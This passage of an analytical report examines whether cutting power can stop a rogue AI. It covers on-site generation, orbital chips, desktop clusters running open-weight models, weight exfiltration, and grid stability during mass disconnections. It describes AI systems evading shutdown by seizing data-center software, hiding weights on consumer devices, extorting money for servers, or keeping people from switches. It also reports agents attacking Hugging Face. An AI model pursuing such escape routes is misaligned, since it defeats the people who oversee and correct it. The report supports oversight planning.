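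A site with both a grid connection and its own power plant is harder to shut off than a site with only one, because two companies have to cut the power at the same time. Colossus 1 and 2 have both. Thomas counts 1,498 MW of operating gas turbines at the two sites, and Epoch AI puts the computing capacity of Colossus 2 alone at 1,246 MW. If the utility disconnected the largest known AI data center, much of it could still have power.

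A nuclear plant does not make a data center fully independent of the grid. Most American reactors shut down automatically when they lose their grid connection, so disconnecting the plant and the data center from the grid together would usually stop both. This would also deprive other customers of a large power station. The plant's owner could instead disconnect the line to the data center and leave the reactor connected to the grid.

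### Why developers pay more to leave the grid

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but developers buy it to start earlier. In November 2026, Newkirk and colleagues estimated how much that time is worth. They compared the grid, a gas plant and two kinds of solar plant with batteries across the continental United States, for a site with 100,000 chips and full power in 99 percent of hours. They calculated each option's levelized cost, which is the discounted cost of building and running the plant divided by the discounted energy it delivers. To this they added the value of the computing that the owner misses while waiting for power, at $2.40 per chip-hour, the price of renting the same chip.

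The grid was usually the cheapest option if waiting time was ignored, but once it was counted, a solar plant that delivers direct current to the building was cheapest in 85 percent of locations. Such a plant takes about two years to build, compared with roughly four for a gas plant and two and a half to five for a grid connection.

At $2.40 an hour, 100,000 idle chips cost their owner about $2.1 billion a year. The study estimates that solar power in West Texas costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour. Where the grid charges 6 cents, the site would pay roughly $170 million a year extra for solar, or about $2 billion over 25 years at the study's 7 percent discount rate. Starting a year earlier would therefore roughly offset the extra cost of solar over those 25 years.

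*Behind the Label* reaches a similar result for gas in Texas, where starting operation about 15 months earlier covers the extra cost of 20 years of on-site power.

Solar's advantage over gas is less certain than the value of getting power quickly. If gas plants take three years instead of four, solar is the better choice in only 55 percent of locations. Newkirk and colleagues modeled gas turbines, which have long waiting lists, but many developers are buying gas engines and fuel cells, which *Behind the Label* says can deliver power 18 to 24 months after the order. At that speed, gas would probably be the better choice in more places. The researchers also based their estimates of grid waiting times on power plants applying to connect, because they had no comparable data for large customers.

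Developers are building gas generation. BloombergNEF finds that renewables have played an extremely limited role in on-site supply because they need more land and can't deliver power on demand. A 100,000-chip site uses about 100 MW on average. Supplying that with solar takes at least 400 MW of panels in a sunny region. At the study's 4.17 acres per megawatt, the panels would cover about 1,700 acres, or seven square kilometers.

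### How grid rules encourage private supply

Grid operators are short of power plants, so they offer better terms to large customers who bring new ones. Under a plan PJM's board set out in January 2026, customers who paired their sites with new generation could get through the connection process faster, while others would face interruptions when PJM ordered them, according to White & Case's *PJM proposes to carve out new services for co-located data centers* (2026).

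FERC approved a fast track for new power plants in June but later rejected the interruption plan. It also requires services for data centers that share a site with a power plant. These services further encourage on-site power, because customers who take less power from the grid pay for less grid service.

Data Center Frontier's *PJM's New Data Center Power Equation* (2026) explains that under PJM's August proposal, the customer could contract for a new plant or battery elsewhere in the region rather than on its own site. If the new plant is a hundred miles away, the data center still receives its power through the utility's breakers, but if it is next door, on the data center's side of the meter, opening those breakers may not stop the chips.

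State laws also encourage private supply. Thomas suggests that Texas's Senate Bill 6, which lets ERCOT cut off large customers in an emergency, may have sped up the shift to private power there. A 2025 Ohio law gives behind-the-meter plants a 45-day approval process with no public hearing and no required consultation with local officials.

Utilities increasingly charge large customers for most of the grid capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not, which gives developers a reason to reserve less and generate more of their own power. But once developers have reserved a large connection, grid electricity is cheaper than running their own gas plant, and the plant gradually becomes a backup.

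Private plants also make it harder for outsiders to tell how much electricity a site uses. Idaho National Laboratory's *MegaWatt Mayhem* (2025) warns that generators and batteries on the customer's side of the meter can hide a data center's real demand from the grid operator. A 300 MW site with a 280 MW gas plant could look like a 20 MW customer. Utilities could correct this by requiring a separate meter on the plant.

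### Gas valves, site gates and spare parts

A data center that leaves the grid still depends on outsiders, unless perhaps it runs on solar power. The table compares what they could withhold.

| What outsiders could withhold | Time until the chips stop | Who controls it | How visible the supply is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel for backup engines | 12 to 96 hours at full load, months for a few racks | Fuel suppliers, and police at the gate | Rows of engines, tanks, about one truck an hour per 100 MW |
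| Pipeline gas for turbines, engines or fuel cells | Minutes to about two hours on batteries, or days if there is also diesel | Pipeline or local gas company | Pipeline, exhaust heat, permits |
| Power from a neighboring nuclear plant | Minutes if there is no backup | Plant owner | Impossible to hide |
| Spare parts and service crews | Weeks to many months | Manufacturers and contractors | Hard to tell from ordinary traffic |
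| Air-quality permit | Months, and only if the owner obeys | State or local regulator | Usually a public record |
| Sunlight | Never | Nobody | Several square kilometers of panels per 100 MW |

Gas is the easiest of these fuels to cut off. A gas plant normally stores no fuel, so it stops soon after someone closes the pipeline valve. In February 2021, power stations across Texas failed during a freeze partly because gas stopped arriving. Supplying a 100 MW plant with liquefied gas by road instead would take 25 to 30 trucks a day, plus equipment to turn the liquid back into gas.

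Batteries would delay the shutdown. Gas engines cannot keep up with the rapid swings in power demand during AI training, so developers add large batteries to absorb them. The batteries planned for Bowling Green hold 678 megawatt-hours, enough to replace the 350 MW plant for just under two hours. Only some gas sites will also have diesel generators. In New Mexico, the developers of Project Jupiter, a site for Oracle and OpenAI, have replaced both the gas turbines and the diesel generators in their plans with up to 2,450 MW of fuel cells.

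An off-grid gas site without diesel could therefore be quicker to stop than a conventional data center. If the gas company closed one valve, the site would run out of power in a couple of hours, while the conventional one has days of fuel in its tanks. But the company would need a reason to close the valve, and the emergency powers in the Federal Power Act cover electricity, not gas. Its lawyers would probably ask for a court order, as a landlord's or a utility's lawyers would.

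The owner of the power plant may also be able to shut it down. The energy company Williams is building the Ohio plants for Meta, and another supplier, VoltaGrid, is installing gas engines at a Texas site for Oracle and OpenAI. These companies have their own control rooms and breakers. If an AI system took over the data center's software, a judge could order the power company to shut down the plant, as long as the plant's controls were separate from the data center's.

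Withholding parts and labor takes much longer. A 100 MW site with fifty diesel engines could expect one breakdown about every 200 hours, according to *Diesel Generators*, and normally has spare engines to cover it. At that rate, half of the engines would still be working after nine months without repairs. Skipping oil changes would ruin them sooner, probably within weeks. This is too slow for an emergency, but it would matter in a prolonged cutoff.

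Permit controls work best before a plant is built. Thomas reports that New Mexico blocked the gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, which will probably miss its 2027 opening as a result. In New Jersey, the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW gas plant that it needs to fulfill a contract with Microsoft. Withdrawing a running plant's permit makes it illegal to operate, but the plant can keep running until the owner complies or someone forces it to shut down.

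### Computing in orbit

Several companies want to put AI data centers in orbit because sunlight is stronger there and, in some orbits, almost continuous. These satellites would have no grid connection or fuel pipe to cut, and police could not block access to them by road.

Computing in orbit began on a very small scale, with a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip that the start-up Starcloud launched in November 2025. The same month, Google announced plans for two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites.

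A 100-megawatt site in orbit would need about 250,000 square meters of solar panels, at roughly 400 watts per square meter. It would also need large radiators, because in a vacuum heat can escape only by radiation. The International Space Station runs on about a thousandth of that power. Running a single copy of a model in orbit is much more practical, since eight chips drawing 15 kilowatts would need about 40 square meters of panels, which would fit on one satellite.

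People could still stop an AI system running on a satellite by other means. The operator can send a command to switch off the chips, but this is a software control and fails if the AI system has taken over the satellite. The authorities could then shut the ground stations and jam the radio links. The chips would keep computing but could not affect anything on Earth, unless the satellite could reach another network by laser. Once a satellite in low orbit stops using its thrusters, it falls back into the atmosphere, usually within about five years at the altitudes where most of them fly.

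Orbital computing is a minor exception to the electricity lever for now. If it grows, authorities would need a way to disconnect the chips without relying on the satellite's main computer, and engineers would have to build it in before launch.

### Solar plants that machines maintain

Cutting electricity might seem to work only until robots can maintain a solar plant without people, because the site would then need nothing that outsiders could withhold. By this argument, an AI system that cut itself off from people before then would also lose its electricity.

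That date may matter less than it seems, because solar plants need little maintenance. Newkirk and colleagues assume that panels lose 1 percent of their output in the first year and 0.55 percent a year after that, so a ten-year-old field would still deliver about 94 percent of its original power. They also assume that the batteries are replaced only once in 27 years. The pumps, power converters and chips would probably fail first, and a site that needed only a few racks could use the others for parts. A solar data center behind a locked fence might therefore run for years without robots.

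Robots that could replace broken parts would extend that time until the spares ran out. After that, the system would need factories for panels, batteries and chips, and mines for lithium and copper. Mining is much harder for robots than swapping panels, since every deposit is different and the ground is unpredictable. Chips would be even harder to replace, because only a few companies can make advanced ones. Outsiders who controlled those factories could still disable the system by withholding parts, but it would take years.

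A crew could also enter the site and disconnect the computer halls from the solar panels. Seven square kilometers of panels are easy to find and hard to defend. In the larger designs that Newkirk and colleagues model, power reaches the halls through a shared high-voltage line, so the crew could isolate them by opening the switches on that line. The panels would stay live in daylight. The crew would need equipment rated for direct current, and someone would have to guard the switches afterwards.

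A solar plant can therefore keep running when outside supplies are cut off, but an electrician who can reach the equipment can still disconnect it. Cutting the power would fail if the AI system could keep people away from the switches, or if its robots could reconnect the cables faster than people could cut them. The system might be able to keep people out long before its robots could maintain the plant, by hiring guards or persuading the site's owner to lock the gate.

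## Running the same models on other hardware

Cutting off a site's grid power, generators and fuel stops its chips, but a copy of the AI system may already exist elsewhere. The argument's fourth premise is that the computation that matters cannot continue on other hardware. This is largely true of training a leading model, because few sites are big enough to take over, but false of running a finished model, which four computers on a desk can do.

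The easiest way to replace a data center is to use another one. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world has about 34 gigawatts of AI computing capacity, so a 100 MW site has roughly 0.3 percent of the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the new AI computing capacity sold each quarter doubles every nine months, so any one site's share keeps shrinking. An eight-chip server costs about $19 an hour to rent at the $2.40 per chip-hour that Newkirk and colleagues use.

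### Memory and bandwidth

A language model writes text one token at a time, and a token averages about three quarters of a word. For each token, the chip reads parameters from memory and calculates with them. The computer therefore needs enough memory to hold all the parameters and enough bandwidth (the speed at which the chip reads from memory) to read them quickly.

Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes a model smaller. Developers usually train with 16 bits per parameter, and people who run models at home often cut this to 4. Xataka's *Mac Studio M5 Ultra (256 GB), análisis*, a Spanish review of a desktop computer, compares the reduction to saving a photograph as a JPEG, which loses some detail that most viewers never notice. A model with 27 billion parameters shrinks from 54 GB to about 18 GB.

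Most of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token needs only a few groups of parameters. The computer has to hold every group, because the next token may need different ones, but it reads only the active groups. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares two models on the same Apple laptop chip. One has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, reading about 40 GB each time, and it writes 8 to 12 tokens a second. The other has 117 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion per token, and it writes 40 to 60 tokens a second.

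Consider a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. At half a byte each, the parameters take up 500 GB, or about 525 GB with the extra numbers that the compressed format needs. The active ones take up 24.5 GB. A computer that reads 800 GB a second can therefore write at most

800 ÷ 24.5 ≈ 33 tokens a second,

which is several times faster than most people read.

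Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is about this size, and anyone can download it. Mistral published the model's weights, or parameters, on October 29, 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*.

Real files are often larger than the calculation suggests. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) describes running Muse Spark Open, a Meta model with 816 billion parameters that takes up about 493 GB at 4 bits. At that rate, a trillion parameters would take up about 600 GB. Either model is too big to run on one Mac Studio, an Apple desktop computer with up to 512 GB of memory, but fits on two.

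Two computers can share a model by splitting it into a front half and a back half. The first computer runs its half for each token and passes the result to the second. This provides enough memory for the model but does not speed it up, because one computer waits while the other works. The computers can instead share the work within each part of the model and do it at the same time. This can be faster, but they have to exchange results many times per token, so they need a fast connection.

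### Four computers on a desk

*1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, December 2025) describes a cluster of four Mac Studio computers that together cost just under $40,000. The cluster ran Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, at about 30 tokens a second. Each computer drew less than 250 watts, so the cluster used no more power than an electric kettle. But Geerling was testing prerelease software and had to restart the cluster repeatedly.

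Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* reports that the same model ran at 25 tokens a second with a new low-delay link between the computers and at 5 with a standard one.

Newer machines are somewhat faster. In October 2026, Apple reported more than 36 tokens a second for Muse Spark Open on four of its latest Mac Studios, each of which reads 1,200 GB a second from memory. If bandwidth were the only limit, four of them could write about 190 tokens a second. Real clusters are much slower than that because exchanging results and doing the calculations also take time. Two computers are enough to run the model at a lower speed, according to MacRumors' *New Mac Studio Can Be Clustered Together for Faster AI Performance* (2026).

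Some models need more memory. Kimi K3, a later model from the same developer, takes up 1.56 TB at 4 bits, according to Pinggy's *Apple Silicon*, which is slightly more than three computers with 512 GB each can hold. New machines are also hard to get. Tom's Hardware's *Going deep on local AI performance benchmarking with Apple's Mac Studio* gives a price of about $12,300 for the computer it tested and a wait of 13 to 15 weeks. Someone who needed a cluster during an emergency would have to use computers that people already own.

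### What a power cut takes away

A data center produces far more output per watt than a desktop computer because it handles many requests together. The chips read the active parameters once and use them for a whole batch of conversations, so the energy used for reading is shared across the batch. A desktop computer can also batch requests, but it has much less spare computing power.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that on one day in February 2025 its service used an average of about 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips, to generate 168 billion tokens. That is about 8,600 tokens a second per server, including the servers that were processing users' prompts. The H800 is a version of the H100, and a server with eight H100s needs about 10.5 kilowatts with cooling, based on figures from Newkirk and colleagues. A 100 MW site could power about 9,500 of them.

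| | 100 MW site | Four desktop computers |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 100,000 kW | About 1 kW |
| Tokens written per second | About 80 million | About 30 |
| Conversations at once | About 4 million | One |
| Words written per day | About 5 trillion | About 2 million |
| Energy per token | About 1.2 joules | About 33 joules |

Matching the site's output would take about 2.7 million of these desktop clusters, which would cost over $100 billion and use 2.7 gigawatts. The comparison is approximate, since DeepSeek's model had a third fewer parameters than Kimi K2 Thinking and chips newer than the H800 do more work per joule, but no plausible error would close a gap that large. Cutting the site's power would remove nearly all of its output, and home computers could not replace it.

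The cut has much less effect on the speed of a single copy. DeepSeek's users received 20 to 22 tokens a second, fewer than Geerling's cluster produces. Data centers can generate text much faster for customers who pay for it, and they also process input far faster. According to Xataka, a desktop computer given a 128,000-token document can take minutes to write its first word. This delay would slow an agent at every step as it worked through long files.

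Whether a few copies are dangerous depends on how much harm each one can do. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not need a hundred megawatts of computing. Fortune counted 17,600 actions by the agents. If they wrote 1,000 tokens per action, one desktop cluster could produce the same output in about a week, roughly the length of the attack. At 10,000 tokens per action, it would need more than two months. These token counts are guesses, and the calculation ignores the time the model spends reading. It also assumes that the model on the cluster is as good at hacking as OpenAI's were.

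### How far behind the open models are

Running a model elsewhere requires its weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can download them. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so how soon others can run a comparable model depends on how long it takes before an open model can do the same things.

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared models on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, compared with three months when Epoch AI measured the lag in October 2025. The 2026 gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

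*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and gives a similar estimate. In June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model scored 60.

Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking, which matters more for a rogue agent. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI put that lag at six to seven months, with the Chinese model GLM-5.3 leading the open models. Mistral released its own model's weights two weeks later. Mistral reports that human graders preferred its model's code to that of every other open model they compared it with, but preferred code from Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, to its model's code 78 percent of the time.

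The true gaps are probably larger than these figures. Edwards and Emberson note that companies do not always release their most capable models, and the index covers only models with enough public test results. OpenAI was testing unreleased models in July 2026 when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A dangerous system is perhaps most likely to appear first inside a laboratory, at a time when no open model could match it.

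Small computers lag further behind. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that developers may tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use could be longer. Such a card has only 32 GB of memory, a sixteenth as much as the largest Mac Studio. A cluster like Geerling's is closer to the frontier because it can hold the largest open models.

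How much these lags matter depends on the danger. If officials fear what any model of a certain ability could do, such as breaking into hospitals' computers, shutting down the one system that can do it gives them four to seven months before an open model catches up, which they could use to fix the hospitals' software. If they fear one particular system with harmful aims of its own, an open model of equal ability doesn't replace it, and what matters is whether that system's own weights have been copied outside the data center.

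Copying 525 GB of weights over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 70 minutes. Developers can slow this down by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights, as Anthropic began doing in 2025. At ten megabits per second, the same copy would take nearly five days, and somebody might notice. The limit has to be in place before the emergency, and it does nothing about a copy that already runs on a customer's machines, as in the Brown scenario.

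Publishing a model's weights also lets other people undo its safety training. Mistral reports that its model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious hacking requests on average, but anyone with the weights can retrain it to stop refusing. Barnett and colleagues list two possible remedies, models that resist such retraining and models that run only on particular hardware. They rate both at the lowest level on their scale of technical readiness.

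### Models spread over the internet

Running a large model on many home computers would avoid the need for a cluster like Geerling's, but the delay in sending messages over the internet would slow the model down. Geerling's low-delay link passed messages between computers in less than 50 microseconds, compared with 300 for the older method. Messages between homes in different cities commonly take around 30,000 microseconds.

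The delay rules out some ways of sharing a model. A large model has perhaps 60 layers, and each token passes through them in order. If several computers split the work of every layer and exchange results twice per layer, they wait 120 times for each token, which adds up to 0.006 seconds over Geerling's link but 3.6 seconds over the internet.

Home computers do better as a chain, in which each one handles a few layers and passes the result on. The trillion-parameter model would need at least 17 gaming cards with 32 GB each. Passing each token through 17 homes would take about half a second, so the chain could generate about two tokens a second, or 130,000 words a day. It could also process several conversations at once, since most of the computers would otherwise be idle, but each would remain slow.

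Petals, a volunteer project that began in 2022, has run models across a chain of volunteers' computers. Its developers first reported about one token a second for a 176-billion-parameter model. They later reported up to six tokens a second for a 70-billion-parameter model and up to four for a 180-billion-parameter model. The chain is also fragile, because it has to reroute the work whenever somebody switches off a computer.

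Training over the internet is harder. The computers have to combine what they have learned, ordinarily after every step. Researchers have found that each group of chips can instead train alone, often for a hundred steps or so, and then exchange a compressed summary with the others. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used this method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on up to 112 H100 chips on three continents. Those chips fit in 14 servers, which would draw about 150 kilowatts with cooling, roughly what a single modern rack needs.

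The projects have grown since then. In March 2026, a group called Covenant AI announced a 72-billion-parameter model that participants had trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. The participants used data center chips, so they were cooperating from small sites rather than homes.

Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computation as those of leading models. Their computation had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would close in about five years. That is unlikely, because the internet projects started very small and further growth requires many more people to contribute expensive chips. For now, cutting power to the few largest sites would stop training of the most capable models, unless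 their owners had other sites of similar size.

### Copies that wait for the power to return

A power cut leaves the model weights on the site's disks, and when the power returns, the computers start up and resume their work unless someone prevents it. Gruetzemacher warns that a rogue system is likely to restart this way by default. He suggests that AI data centers should have a safe mode for use after an incident, so that engineers can inspect the machines before any model runs.

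The more difficult case is the system that Gruetzemacher imagines, which hides pieces of its weights on consumer devices and restarts as the emergency ends, with the advantage of knowing how people had stopped it. Hiding the weights would be difficult. The system would first need passwords for many devices, and he thinks it would have to be good at hacking or persuasion and at planning far ahead. Evaluators measure some of the skills needed for self-replication, such as obtaining computing resources, but success at those skills doesn't establish that a system can replicate itself.

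An agent built on an open-weight model would have less to hide, because it could download the weights again and would need to keep only its harness, the program that gives a model its instructions, memory and tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, told USA Today that a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can exist anywhere on the internet. He thinks the only guaranteed way to stop such an agent is to shut down the whole internet, which would do far more damage than a local power cut.

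One reply is that a few slow, hidden copies are a much smaller threat than a system with a data center behind it, and Gruetzemacher partly agrees. He expects a system scattered over home devices to need an excessive amount of computing and to respond very slowly. The calculations above support him on speed, since a chain of home computers would write perhaps two tokens a second, whereas a 100 MW site can write 80 million. He also says that the first stage of a response doesn't have to destroy the system, as long as the system can no longer act freely.

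The reply is weaker if the remnant can grow. At $19 an hour, an eight-chip server costs about $460 a day, which an agent that extorts money from companies could easily afford. The agent would also need a cloud company to accept its account, and companies could check new customers more carefully after an emergency. If they did, the remnant would probably stay small; otherwise, the power cut would delay its growth only until it had stolen some money and rented a server.

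Large numbers of weak copies could also be a problem. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of moderately capable agents on cloud servers and consumer devices that people would struggle to eradicate because the agents are numerous and keep copying themselves. Cutting power to a large site would barely affect such a swarm.

Vermeer has proposed building an AI system to hunt down rogue ones, but Gruetzemacher notes that it would probably need as much freedom as the systems it hunted. The surest method is to keep the emergency measures in force indefinitely or replace the affected equipment. He doubts that any government would do this unless the damage had come close to threatening humanity's survival, because the rogue system would have gone quiet and people would want their networks back.

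Restricting home computers in advance would be harder still. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt dangerous AI work worldwide, hope to exempt consumer computers from monitoring unless sufficiently advanced models have already spread or dangerous work needs very little computing. They also think the technology for monitoring consumer hardware isn't ready.

### Computers in other countries

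An electric utility can disconnect only its own customers. If a copy of the system is running in another country, American officials cannot cut its power directly and have to persuade or force someone else to act.

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that about a quarter of the computing power of the AI supercomputers it had cataloged was outside the United States, including about 15 percent in China. Even China's share is thousands of times more than one copy of a model needs. An agent can use computers abroad without moving itself there. USA Today quotes Nguyen as saying that a harness that loses its connection to one American company's model can switch to another's, and finally to a Chinese model abroad.

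American authorities have some influence over foreign sites. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run data centers in many countries, and an American judge can order an American company to switch off machines it controls in Frankfurt or Singapore. The order depends on the company's staff and software, so it fails if the AI system has taken over that software. A foreign company that owns its building can ignore such an order.

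Agreement between governments is the direct way to reach those sites. Gruetzemacher argues that no single country could contain a system spread across borders without cooperating with others or violating their sovereignty, and he recommends negotiating joint shutdown procedures beforehand. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, already requires each member to have a contact point available at all hours, mainly to preserve and collect evidence. Similar contact points could pass on requests to disconnect a site, but each government would still need a domestic law that let it comply. The United States has no clear law allowing this on its own territory.

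Governments may also disagree about whether a model is dangerous. A country whose hospitals or army relied on the model would lose more by switching it off than one that did not use it, and it might suspect that the request was meant to hold back its industry. Even if it agreed, other countries would find it hard to check that every copy had stopped, because satellites can show that a large site has gone cold but not that someone has switched off a rack in an ordinary office building.

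If agreement fails, the remaining option is coercion. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Each state would threaten to sabotage any rival's project that seemed likely to give it a dominant AI system, and the threat would discourage all of them from trying. The plan also includes measures against terrorists and other rogue actors, such as export controls on chips and better security for model weights. Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt that the deterrent would be stable. Nuclear deterrence relies on an unmistakable event, the launch of a missile, but states might disagree about when an AI project had become intolerable. They would have to judge this from incomplete intelligence,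 and a mistaken attack could start a war. Destroying a building would also leave the knowledge behind a project intact, and a state that expected sabotage could disperse its computing or put it underground.

This kind of deterrence is aimed mainly at the development of powerful systems, which still requires large sites that rivals can see. It is much less useful against a finished model whose weights are already abroad. The state where a copy is running may not know it is there, and threats would not help that state find it.

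## What disconnecting many data centers at once does to the grid

The argument's fifth premise is that the harm from cutting the power is bearable, and that harm includes the disturbance to the grid. Disconnecting one data center has little effect on the grid, but disconnecting many at once raises its voltage and frequency. If they rise too far, power plants shut down to protect themselves and a whole region can lose electricity.

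### Why a sudden drop in demand is dangerous

Grids store very little electricity, so power plants must generate as much as customers use from second to second. Most plants generate power with heavy rotors that spin in step with the grid's alternating current, which runs at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), in North America. When demand drops suddenly, the plants briefly keep producing as much as before. The surplus speeds up the rotors, which raises the grid's frequency.

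A short formula gives the initial rate of the rise:

rate of frequency change = *f*₀ × Δ*P* / (2 × *E*)

Here *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the demand lost, and *E* is the kinetic energy stored in all the spinning machines, in gigawatt-seconds (GW·s). The 2 is there because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so adding 1 percent to a rotor's energy makes it spin half a percent faster.

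Suppose a 60 Hz grid stores 100 GW·s of energy in its spinning rotors and loses 1.5 GW of demand. In one second, the surplus adds 1.5 GW·s, or 1.5 percent, to the stored energy. The rotors then spin 0.75 percent faster, so the frequency rises by 0.45 Hz per second. If the grid lost 10 GW of demand, the frequency would rise by 3 Hz per second. Measurements from real disturbances support this calculation. Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, plotted the change in frequency in the first half second after generator failures against the lost megawatts divided by stored energy, and the points lie roughly along a straight line.

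Automatic controls slow the rise in frequency by reducing the turbines' output within seconds. But plants already running at minimum output can't reduce it further, as POWER Magazine points out. If the controls can't reduce output fast or far enough, protective equipment disconnects generators to prevent damage. When too many disconnect, the surplus of power turns into a shortage, and automatic relays start cutting off customers to stop the frequency from collapsing.

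Voltage also rises, because power lines lose less voltage when they carry less current. Operators normally make up for those losses with capacitor banks, which raise the voltage nearby. When the demand disappears, the banks push the voltage too high until someone switches them off. High voltage alone can bring down a grid. In Spain and Portugal on April 28, 2025, it made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further, and both countries lost power within seconds.

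### How much Texas and the East can lose

Texas has its own grid, with few links to its neighbors, so its generators must handle disturbances almost alone. In a study of how data centers should reconnect after a fault, ERCOT (2026) assumed about 201 GW·s of stored energy, or inertia, in its base case and about 174 GW·s in a case with fewer generators running. ERCOT's *Inertia* (2018) explains how to calculate critical inertia, the lowest level at which the grid can run reliably with its present controls. ERCOT has put that level at about 100 GW·s, the figure in the document's worked example.

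The Eastern grid, which covers most of the United States and Canada east of the Rockies, is several times larger. If it has 400 GW of generators spinning, and each stores about three seconds' worth of its full output, *E* is around 1,200 GW·s. This estimate is rough, but even if it is far off, the Eastern grid is much harder to disturb than the Texas grid.

| Grid | Stored energy | Initial rise after losing 1.5 GW | Initial rise after losing 10 GW |
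|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example, near the Texan minimum | 100 GW·s | 0.45 Hz per second | 3.0 Hz per second |
| Texas, fewer generators running | 174 GW·s | 0.26 Hz per second | 1.7 Hz per second |
| Texas, base case | 201 GW·s | 0.22 Hz per second | 1.5 Hz per second |
| Eastern grid, rough estimate | 1,200 GW·s | 0.04 Hz per second | 0.25 Hz per second |

ERCOT has set a limit on how much demand Texas can safely lose at once. In June 2026 it put the limit at 3,200 MW, beyond which the grid's frequency might become unstable (ERCOT, 2026). The previous September it had used 2,600 MW (ERCOT, 2025). The analysis behind the limit mainly considered stored energy and the reserve of generators that can reduce their output quickly, according to ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025).

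ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, warns in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) that cascading outages become a risk when more than 3,200 MW of computing demand in one area could drop off together, and that new transmission lines can't fully remove the risk. Developers have asked it to study connections for more than 375,000 MW of computing sites by 2030, over four times the grid's record demand. Most of those sites will probably never open, but 1 percent of that capacity would exceed 3,200 MW if it were all in one area.

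### Three mass disconnections in Virginia

Large groups of data centers have disconnected from the grid together three times in Northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of them. Each time, a transmission line failed, the voltage dipped for a fraction of a second, and equipment inside the data centers switched them to backup power without anyone ordering it.

| | July 10, 2024 | February 17, 2025 | July 22, 2026 |
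|---|---|---|---|
| What failed | A lightning arrester on a transmission line | A high-voltage line | A conductor that came loose from its fitting |
| Demand lost | About 1,500 MW | 1,500 to 1,800 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | PJM gives none | 60.092 Hz |
| Voltage | Up to 7 percent above normal | PJM gives none | High enough to make more sites disconnect |
| What operators did | Switched off capacitor banks | Acted quickly to restore the balance | Reduced generation and lowered the voltage |
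| What the sites ran on | Batteries and backup generators, most of them for hours | Backup power | Backup generators, for up to 30 minutes |

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, investigated the 2024 event. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, the line's protection worked properly and utility equipment disconnected none of the lost demand, all of which was data centers. In slides presented to a Texas working group, NERC (2025) counted about 60 connection points, each drawing between 2 and 85 MW. The grid's frequency took about four minutes to settle. About 1,260 MW stayed off the grid for hours, partly because some of the sites' equipment remains on backup power until staff switch it back by hand.

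NERC judged that neither the frequency nor the voltage had reached a dangerous level. It was concerned about the size of the event, because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant but not for so much demand disappearing at once. Alison Silverstein, a former adviser to FERC's chairman, said the event showed that data centers could cause cascading outages across a region, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Big Tech’s data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* (2025).

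PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* puts the size of the 2025 event at about 1,500 MW. NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put it at 1,800 MW and blamed voltage problems, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. About 40 data centers switched to backup power, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blog MishTalk.

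The 2026 event was more than twice as large as either. At 7:56 a.m., PJM's demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW in about a minute (Wharton, 2026, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*). Over 30 seconds in the middle of that minute, the power flowing from PJM into neighboring grids rose by about 3,200 MW. The rest of the Eastern grid was absorbing most of the surplus. An isolated grid like Texas's could not rely on its neighbors to do this.

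*Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reported a voltage disturbance from Washington, D.C., to Chicago. Some people in Northern Virginia noticed flickering lights and noisy air conditioners, according to *Three Points on One Interconnection*, a blog post by the power engineer kilovar1959. There was no cascading blackout, and Ting, which has electrical sensors in many homes, found that the largest voltage swings stayed in Virginia and Maryland. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, and the rules allow thirty.

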